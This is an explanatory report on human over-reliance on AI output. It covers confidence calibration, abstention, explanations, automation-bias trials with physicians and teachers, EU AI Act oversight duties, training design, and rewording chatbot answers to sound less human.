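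A company may have legal reasons for a disclaimer, but Blanchard and colleagues think it offers limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

General warnings can also describe the system's leanings. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, on topics such as a favourite food or a request for leave. GPT-4o suggested ways to complete their sentences as they typed. Three of the four groups first saw bar charts of "the AI's values", based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey,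 an international opinion survey.

The AI supplied 36% of the final text for people who saw no chart. Its share was a fifth lower on average across the three groups with a chart, but the difference was significant only for people who saw the chart before anything else. The AI supplied 24% of their text, and their essays also resembled one another less. People who had first filled in the survey themselves, or who saw their own values beside the AI's, showed no clear change. The significant result is less certain than it looks, because the test's degrees of freedom match the number of essays rather than the number of writers, as if each person's two essays were independent.

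Gao and colleagues call this reduced reliance, and for personal stories, writing more in one's own words may be what a team wants. But no suggestion in the experiment was right or wrong, so the result can't show better judgement. The researchers also found that most suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so participants could hardly have been picking out the slanted ones. The chart probably prompted them to write more themselves.

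### Making and checking a confidence label

Unlike a general warning, a label such as "90% confident" is meant to separate likely answers from doubtful ones. The software can produce the number from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, as in the highlighting experiment. It can also put the same question to the model many times and count how often the same answer returns, or ask the model to state a percentage. With any of these methods, the raw number needs to be corrected using questions with known answers. If answers that score 0.9 are right 70% of the time, the interface should show 70%.

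Teams usually check confidence labels by calculating expected calibration error, the weighted average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They group the answers by label, find the size of the gap in each group, multiply it by that group's share of all answers, and add the results.

| Label | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 |
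| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 × 0.40 = 0.00 |

The error is 0.12 + 0.00 = 0.12, where zero would be perfect. All of it comes from the answers the system labelled most confident, which people are least likely to check.

A gap of this size can change whether a user should check the AI's output. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches a mistake, and a missed mistake wastes fifteen minutes. If the true error rate were 10%, skipping the check would waste a minute and a half on average, so skipping would make sense. But the real error rate behind the 90% label is 30%, so skipping wastes four and a half minutes on average. A user who trusts the label will skip checks that would save time on average.

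The measure can also make a label look more accurate than it is. The 40 answers labelled 60% might include 20 about dates, with 18 right, and 20 about law, with 6 right. The gap for the group is zero, although the label is wrong for both subjects. A team therefore has to compute the error separately for each kind of question its users ask. It also needs more than 100 answers. With 40 answers in a group, the measured accuracy can easily be off by 15 points, and reducing that to 5 points takes about 400 answers per group.

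Good calibration does not make a label useful either. In the example, 66 of the 100 answers are right, so a system that put "66%" on every answer would have a calibration error of zero but would not help users decide which ones to check. Correcting the 90% label to 70% also brings the error to zero, but the labels still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. A user who accepted everything marked 70% and rejected everything marked 60% would accept 18 of the 34 wrong answers (53% over-reliance) and reject 24 of the 66 right ones (36% under-reliance). On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, this user would be right 58 times, compared with 66 times for a user who accepted every answer.

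### When the model says how sure it is

When a model writes "I'm 95% sure", it generates the percentage in the same way as the rest of its answer, without necessarily checking how often it has been right on similar questions. Training can widen the gap between stated confidence and accuracy if it rewards answers that sound sure or penalises the model for not answering. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) concludes that current models default to confident, fluent answers and can't reliably express uncertainty. It also argues that uncertainty is harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems, which choose from a fixed set of outputs.

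That judgement is a general one and gives no error figure for any particular model, and newer models may do better. A team should test the model it deploys, using the wording its users will see, and test again whenever the model changes. A model may contain information about its uncertainty even when its wording doesn't convey it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which researchers matched the wording of a model's explanations to its internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

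AI systems can express doubt in words instead of numbers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people looked up medical information with a search engine built on a language model. Some saw answers with first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", and others saw impersonal hedges. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that first-person hedges can reduce over-reliance when people look up facts.

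The effect of such hedges on appropriate reliance depends on which answers include them. If nearly every answer has a hedge, users will get used to it as they do to a disclaimer. Hedges that appear mostly on wrong answers give people a reason to check those answers, but they have to be based on a measured signal rather than the model's writing habits. A first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure" also suggests someone who is doubting. A team that wants fewer human-like cues could write "Sources disagree on this dose", which also tells the user what to look up.

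### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also respond to its uncertainty by giving no answer, which researchers call abstention. This prevents users from accepting a wrong answer, but it also withholds some correct ones. Refusals often frustrate people, who might then follow less of the advice the system does give.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested that possibility on 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, of which two were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other group had read that the AI gives advice only when its input is likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions they saw only "No advice available". The researchers compared how often people switched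 to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the roughly 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance was 38% with constant advice and 53% with the abstaining system. Among the rest it was 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts did not become keener on the advice over time. When their first answer was wrong, acceptance of constant advice fell from 57% early on to 41% later, while acceptance under the abstaining system went from 61% to 67%. Participants' actual accuracy made no detectable difference to the effect.

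The researchers suggest that the silences spared self-rated experts the effort of weighing another recommendation. These participants did report about a fifth less mental burden, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, leaving most of the increase unexplained.

For a team worried about over-reliance, the larger limitation is that the AI never gave wrong advice and withheld advice at random. Accepting more of its advice was therefore harmless by design, and it helped when a user's first answer was wrong. With a system that makes mistakes, the same 15-point increase in acceptance could be harmful, since confident users would accept more of the wrong advice too. A real system that abstains should give less wrong advice, but only if it measures its uncertainty well, which the experiment deliberately did not test.

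The message shown when an AI gives no advice also needs careful wording. People who have read that the AI gives advice only when it can help may take "No advice available" as approval of their own answer. A message such as "The documents do not cover this case, so check with the pensions office" is harder to misread.

### Explanations

Explaining an AI's answer can help people judge whether the reasons for it hold. In five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. In a large maze, for example, following a marked route and watching for walls is much quicker than finding a route. If following the explanation takes as much work as solving the maze, people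 may skip it and accept the answer.

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, checking the AI's advice meant redoing most or all of the task. To check an argument for one option of a logic question, participants had to work through the question again. To check the AI's calculation for a jar of beans, they had to judge how many beans fit in a layer, which is most of the original task. Highlighting a few words of such advice was therefore unlikely to help much.

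In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies, about a third of them set in healthcare, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve decisions, and can strengthen misplaced trust. In one study, 92 radiologists read mammograms with heatmaps that marked the areas on which the AI had based its suggestion. The heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected the others. In another study, 41 participants screened chemotherapy prescriptions with four kinds of explanation, none of which made them significantly better at spotting wrong recommendations.

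Changing the length of an explanation is not a simple way to reduce over-reliance. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants in which explanations with little information were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. In a study of personnel selection with 1,403 participants, complex explanations added to the mental load and made the information harder to use. The review treats this as a tension between simplicity and detail. The maze experiments suggest a more practical measure, which is how long someone takes to find a mistake using the explanation. A short explanation can be enough, such as one sentence quoted from the right page of a contract.

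The 35 studies differ widely in task and in how they measured reliance, so the review can't show how likely an explanation is to work in a new product. The review also excluded conference papers, where much research on interfaces appears. Still, some of the failures occurred among professionals judging cases in their own field, so they are hard to attribute to careless online workers.

Chatbots can also produce a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Blanchard and colleagues report another experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which people answered factual questions with a language model. Explanations made the answers seem better, led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Users can check a claim against a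 source, whereas an explanation can make them feel that the claim has already been checked. The reasoning that some chatbots display before an answer carries the same risk and is also a human-like cue.

### What an indicator must let people do

A useful indicator lets people pick out the answers most likely to be wrong and check them with less effort than doing the task themselves. A calibrated percentage without supporting information helps people identify doubtful answers but not check them, while a source link on every answer helps with checking but doesn't show which answers are most doubtful. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment that came closer to meeting both needs by combining a general warning that the AI might err with a dashboard of candidate information that people could consult. Ninety-three participants used the dashboard to select job candidates, and those who knew that the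 AI might err examined its recommendations more thoroughly. More thorough examination was associated with more accurate decisions. Stressing participants' personal responsibility had no significant effect. Participants examined less when the dashboard gave only one overall matching score for each candidate than when it showed separate scores for education, skills and personality.

The first condition depends on the system's error rate as well as the quality of the signal. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 80 wrong answers and 90 right ones. Nearly half of the flags are justified, and a user who checks all 170 catches 80 of the 100 mistakes. If the model improves until only 20 in 1,000 answers are wrong, the same indicator flags 16 wrong answers and 98 right ones. Six in seven flags are then false alarms, and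 people will learn to ignore them. The team would have to raise the threshold for a flag, which would leave more mistakes unflagged, so someone should still check a random sample of unflagged answers.

A team can test whether an indicator does more than a general warning would. It gives testers questions with known answers and splits the testers into three groups: one sees no indicator, one sees the real one, and one sees the same number of flags or percentages shuffled at random among the AI's answers. If over-reliance falls as much with the shuffled indicator as with the real one, the flags have only made people warier. The real indicator is worth keeping if people who see it accept fewer wrong answers than the shuffled group without rejecting more right ones. The test should use past cases, because a shuffled indicator on live work would mislead the people who depend on it.

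## A trial of physicians trained in AI literacy

A confidence label helps only people who know how to use it. An organisation that wants its staff to learn this will probably give them a course in AI literacy, which covers what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output. A randomised trial in Pakistan tested physicians who had taken such a course, and its result is easy to misread.

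### How the trial worked

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the preprint of the trial, which ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on the capabilities of language models, prompt writing and critical evaluation of AI output. The researchers randomly split them into two groups of 22 and gave each physician 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could use conventional resources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

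One group received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six cases' recommendations. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's public record, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. The cases came in random order to prevent anyone from working out a pattern.

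According to the plan the researchers registered in advance, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians had to name three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
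|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but the two groups received different advice on only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was twice the average, or about 29 points for the top diagnosis before adjustment (2 × 14.4). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The doubling would not hold if physicians who caught one error then distrusted the correct recommendations too.

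Half of the recommendations in the second group were wrong, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a system in use. The researchers also created the errors themselves, and a model's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

### What the trial can't say about training

Every physician in the trial had taken the course. The researchers compared those who received some wrong advice with those who received none, so the 14 points measure the effect of the wrong advice. Physicians still showed automation bias after 20 hours of training, but the trial doesn't show whether the course reduced it, because untrained physicians might have lost 30 points or the same 14.

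The trial had no group working without AI either, so it can't show whether physicians who received flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. Yet *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), the abstract of a talk by one of the researchers, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians". It also credits a course in AI literacy with raising diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points in an earlier trial.

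In the earlier trial, described in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 physicians had learned to use language models. The researchers gave a random half of them access to one. That half scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The adjusted difference of 27.5 points measures the effect of having the model among trained physicians, not the effect of training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could use it, so trained physicians may also reject or overlook a good deal of correct advice.

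The group with flawed advice (73.3%) and the group without AI (42.6%) were in separate trials, which tested different physicians, possibly on different cases, and half of the advice in the flawed group was right. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't show that even a faulty assistant is better than none.

To measure a course's effect, an organisation has to compare staff who have taken it with staff who haven't. It can train a randomly chosen half this month and the rest next month, and ask both halves in between to judge the same set of right and wrong AI outputs. A before-and-after test isn't enough if people get the AI at the same time as the course, because either could have caused any improvement.

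A follow-up trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested adding behavioral nudges to training. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating for each case, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. The researchers derived the ratings by averaging the judgements of three other language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

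A signal that varies by case therefore seems to add something that training had not provided, though the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The cues could also lower scores in ordinary use if the advice is wrong less often there. Suppose they raised scores by 20 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by 5 where it was right. If the advice were wrong in half of the cases, the average gain would be 7.5 points, close to what the trial found. If it were wrong in one case in twenty, the same cues would lower the average by almost 4 points. The preprint's abstract doesn't rule this out, because it gives only one score for all six cases.

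### Citations that appear to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) directly recorded how often individual physicians gave up a right answer, which the Pakistani trials couldn't show because they compared groups. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right, and could then change their own.

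Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones. How they used the advice depended heavily on what they made of the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

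A citation that seemed to support the answer made physicians much more likely to accept it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Their overall tendency to accept or reject answers, c, was about 0.9 (towards rejection) without apparent support and −0.6 (towards acceptance) with it. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, d′, was about 1.0 without apparent support and 0.3 with it, but this difference is uncertain because it is based on only 48 cases of wrong advice.

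The physicians had reason to trust answers that seemed to be supported by a citation, because apparent support was a useful signal on average. On the questions that three of them rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. However, the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations could look more influential than they were. A physician who already half believed CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously.

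Chanda and colleagues did not vary training, so their results can't be compared with the Pakistani trial's to estimate the value of training. The results do suggest that "check the source" is incomplete advice, because a guideline can match the AI's claim exactly and still apply to a different kind of patient. People who learn to confirm that a source supports an answer also need to learn to check whether the source applies to the case at hand.

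### Teachers and a grade that was too harsh

The errors in the medical studies took expertise to find, but an experiment with teachers used errors that anyone could find by counting. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers across Greece a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect. For some teachers, four parts were correct and the fair grade was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others, one part was correct and the fair grade was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly varied whether teachers were told the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system. Each teacher saw one exercise and entered the grade they thought it deserved.

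When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points away from the fair grade, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. About half of the three-point error therefore remained in both groups. The study's headline figure, a 22% larger gap for the AI group, comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, while the raw difference was 0.20 points, or 14%. When the grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

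The teachers had the evidence on the screen, but the experiment doesn't show whether they skipped the list or read it and deferred to the grade. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to how able and responsible teachers thought the AI was when it graded harshly. That explanation is hard to reconcile with another of their results, since teachers rated the source less favourably on average when it was an AI, whether the grade was harsh or lenient. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

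Whatever the cause, the asymmetry is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch mistakes. A school that tested its teachers only with inflated grades could find that they treat the AI's mistakes like a colleague's, and never notice that the teachers let undeserved low grades stand. The same could happen with an AI that screens benefit claims or job applications if strictness makes its decisions look careful.

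The teachers who deferred most were younger, highly educated and confident with technology. Jang Yoon-woo, covering the study in the South Korean *Herald Business*, reports that the dividing line was age 51 and that humanities teachers deferred more than mathematics and science teachers. These traits weren't randomly assigned, so the pattern doesn't prove that confidence with technology causes deference. Still, it makes self-rated skill with AI a poor way to choose reviewers, and a course that mainly makes people comfortable with the tool might not make them better at overseeing it.

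Experience in the task itself may offer more protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Since even they got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, seniority is not a reliable safeguard.

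### Paying people to be right

People may also accept wrong output because they have little reason to check it. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In their puzzle experiments, faulty advice lowered accuracy and correct advice raised it. In the third experiment, they paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they were right. Those participants did better, but wrong advice still reduced their accuracy.

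So carelessness explains part of the problem but not all of it. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, we can't tell which of them helped. Feedback is more practical for most teams, because a team has to know the right answer before it can pay a bonus for accuracy, and if it knows the answer it can simply tell people. Outside the laboratory, though, a physician may not learn that a diagnosis was wrong until weeks later, if ever.

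### The EU's duty to make overseers aware

European law relies heavily on awareness. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider, the company that develops such a system, to deliver it in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names.

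The duty does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Separately, the version of Article 4 that the EU adopted in 2024 required providers of AI systems and deployers (the organisations that use them) to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. This requirement applied from 2 February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such efforts. Companies should therefore work from the amended text rather than older compliance guides.

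In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students classified images of tissue for an invented disease, 60 with advice from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake and then 25 alone. Students followed fewer wrong suggestions if they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In the third experiment, the warning gave some protection, but people who received AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it.

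People could do the task well without help, so ignoring the AI did them little harm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much harm a warning does when the AI is more accurate than the user. They do show that people can know about the risk and still make mistakes they would have avoided without the AI.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main legal criticism is that the duty to raise awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead or as well. Automation bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, time and training, while the provider controls the interface and the instructions. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue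 that it should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers would also have to raise awareness.

Enforcement would be difficult even then. Awareness is a state of mind, and a provider could claim to have complied by putting a paragraph in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that argument because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But one bad decision can't prove that the overseer was biased, and re-running the process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers had been told or check timestamps for decisions made too quickly.

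Sometimes nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's fairness threshold of 80%. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether an overseer who lets the list stand deferred to the software or looked at the candidates and judged the selection fair.

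The duty could also lead providers to discourage reliance too much. Article 14 names only the danger of over-reliance, so a provider worried about fines might fill its interface with doubts about its own output. Staff would then reject some correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the applicants or patients concerned. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that lawmakers may have accepted this deliberately, preferring occasional human error to letting a machine decide in practice.

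There is still a good case for the duty. Providers are often the only ones who know where a system fails, and the Act already requires them to document its expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people, and its foreseeable unintended outcomes. A duty to keep overseers aware gives providers a reason to pass on that knowledge in a form overseers can use, and gives deployers grounds to request it before buying. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, so that a generic notice would no longer be enough. The duty's effect will depend largely on whether those standards require evidence that overseers catch errors or only evidence that someone informed them.

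### What a course should contain

One of the three topics in the Pakistani course was writing better prompts, which helps people get better answers but not recognise wrong ones. The evidence favours spending more training time on the particular system and its mistakes.

The course should start with the system's known failures, since descriptions of these have helped people catch more errors. For example, a teacher who reads "It gave too low a grade to 12 of 60 answers written in dialect" knows which grades to check. The example also gives the number of errors instead of successes, as Vicente and Matute's more effective wording did. The list of failures needs updating whenever the model changes, because outdated descriptions may lead people to check the wrong answers.

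People then need practice on real outputs, some of them wrong. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a 2026 pilot for medical students that followed a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits with an exercise using a chatbot. For a team building its own exercise, the studies suggest which errors to include:

- errors that are too strict as well as too lenient, because the Greek teachers deferred to the AI more only on harsh grades
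- wrong answers with a citation that appears to support them, because these misled the dermatologists most
- plenty of right answers, so that people can't do well by rejecting everything

The practice set will usually contain a much higher share of errors than people see at work. Unless the trainer tells them this, they may leave the course expecting half of the AI's answers to be wrong.

Feedback should follow each case and show the evidence that would have settled it, such as the line in the patient's record or the part of the exercise that the AI marked wrongly. It should cover correct answers that people rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted. Practising on wrong outputs without feedback could do harm. In an earlier study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they stopped working with it.

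A test on fresh cases can show whether the course worked. It is best to score the group rather than each person, because someone who accepts four of ten wrong outputs could easily have accepted two or six on another day. If twenty people each judge ten wrong outputs, the team can use the 200 judgements to estimate the group's over-reliance to within about seven percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if the same outputs fool everyone. The team needs a similar number of right outputs to measure under-reliance. Repeating the test a few months later would show how quickly the skill fades, but only checks during ordinary work can show whether people use it there.

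## Rewriting a chatbot's answers to sound less human

Courses change what people know about an AI system. The team behind a chatbot can also change its wording, removing phrases like "I know how you feel" from its answers. This may not work. Superficial cues led users of ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum, to credit it with understanding, and Freire and colleagues think fluent language models make this more likely. Removing a few phrases may leave many other cues. Users who stop thinking of a chatbot as human may also still believe everything it produces.

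### How 350 people edited AI answers

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects ways to make generated text less human-like. It started with 20 recent or influential papers. Eleven proposed changes to a system's output, and only five of those tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. The papers yielded nine types of change, such as removing "I" or stating that the system is not human.

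In July 2024 the researchers recruited 350 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They took 700 user messages and AI responses from public datasets, including real conversations with chatbots, and had two people assess each response. Participants highlighted the words that seemed human-like, rated the whole response on a five-point scale, chose reasons from a list, and rewrote the response to make it less human-like.

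At least one reader found something human-like in about 80% of the responses. Readers noticed apparent feelings or opinions in 46% of them, social skills in 42%, cognitive abilities in 40%, a sense of self in 38% and physical actions in 18%. The rewrites brought the list to 28 types of edit, 13 of which had not appeared in the papers. Some edits changed the tone, as when "I'm ready!" became "Prepared for input." Participants also changed the content by cutting direct advice and unrequested detail, adding sources, and correcting mistakes, because some of them regarded making mistakes as human.

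Participants disagreed about uncertainty. Some deleted "maybe" and "probably" because these words suggested the system had a mind that could doubt, while others added such words to statements of opinion. Some removed sentences about the system's limits, including one saying it was not designed to diagnose, while others added them. Participants also removed politeness that sounded like a customer-service script but added it where a response seemed rude. One person changed a claim to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012 into a claim to have been a "young AI" then, which still gave the system an invented past. When the researchers asked whether people preferred more human-like text, the answers were spread across all five options.

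The disagreement about uncertainty matters most for over-reliance, because deleting "probably" may make a sentence less human-like but also removes a reason to check it. Cheng and colleagues did not test how readers responded to the edited versions, so their inventory is a list of ideas to test. Its contributors had also chosen a task advertised as about human-like AI, and they could edit only the cues they noticed.

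### One answer, line by line

A companion study, *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), gives a more detailed list, with 19 types of expression that can make a system seem human. To build it, the researchers collected 395 outputs from 50 articles, posts and papers in which someone had described a system as human-like or harmful, and at least two of them annotated each output. In one example, Meta's AI offered an almost-new portable air conditioner "that I never ended up using".

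The taxonomy can guide a rewrite. Suppose a tenant in England tells a chatbot that the landlord wants to keep the whole deposit because of a scratched floor, and asks what to do. The left column below contains an invented answer, and the middle column lists the types of expression in each sentence.

| Original | Type of expression | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry, I'd be furious too. | Emotions, reciprocation | You can challenge this deduction, usually without going to court. |
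| The same thing happened to me in my first flat. | Embodiment, recall | (deleted) |
| I think your landlord is being completely unreasonable. | Perspectives, morality | A landlord can charge for damage but not for fair wear and tear. The age of the floor and its condition when you moved in both matter. |
| I've thought it over and I'm confident you'll win. | Intelligence, self-assessment | The result depends on the evidence. Look for the check-in report and dated photographs. |
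| If I were you, I'd ask for a breakdown of the costs. | Perspectives, self-comparison | Ask the landlord in writing for a breakdown of the costs. If you can't agree, ask the deposit protection scheme about its free dispute service. |
| I'm always here for you, so tell me how it goes! | Relationships | To get a draft letter, enter the date you moved out and the amount claimed. |

The sentence about the first flat is false, so the tenant loses nothing when it is deleted. The opinion about the landlord and the prediction of victory had to be replaced, because the tenant wants to know how strong the case is. The rewrite gives the test that applies and the evidence that would settle it. This probably does more than removing "I" to help the tenant judge the answer. A team comparing the two versions would have to remember that they differ in content as well as tone.

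The rewrite keeps "you" and direct instructions, which some of Cheng and colleagues' participants removed, because the tenant asked what to do and the answer would be harder to follow without them. It also leaves out "As an AI, I have no feelings" because, as DeVrio and colleagues point out, statements about how a system differs from humans can still suggest that it reflects on itself. Their example is a system saying it has never experienced loneliness "as a human does".

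### What single cues do

Experiments that change one cue at a time have found mixed and often small effects. In a 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, replacing "the system" with "I" did not raise overall anthropomorphism, even though "I" is among the first things style rules prohibit. In another experiment, empathic wording had an effect only when the chatbot was openly artificial.

The second result suggests that a cue's effect can depend on what surrounds it, but *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy on Human Prosocial Behavior Toward Chatbots* (2025) found no such interaction among 244 participants. Giving a chatbot a human identity raised people's average emotional empathy towards it from 3.71 to 4.34, but accounted for less than 3% of the variation in that empathy. Emotional expressions also raised empathy, while non-verbal expressions did not. The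 comparison did not measure whether people accepted the chatbot's advice, which is different from feeling empathy for it.

A product's description can influence how people see it before they use it. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, compared human-like descriptions of technical systems with plainer ones. In their first study, when the human-like description presented the system as thinking or knowing, people's answers about personal trust favoured it in 363 of 642 comparisons (56.5%). Descriptions that gave the system agency or used biological metaphors had no significant advantage, at 47.3% and 47.6%. A team with time to edit only part of its documentation could sensibly start with the verbs of thinking and knowing.

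### Four weeks of text and voice

Most of these experiments involve brief encounters. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The MIT Media Lab describes the trial as pre-registered and designed to identify the causal effects of particular features.

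The text groups used ordinary ChatGPT. For the voice groups, the researchers wrote system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt made ChatGPT more professional, and the other made it more responsive and expressive. The prompts changed what ChatGPT said as well as how it sounded, so the trial can't isolate the effect of voice.

In their revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

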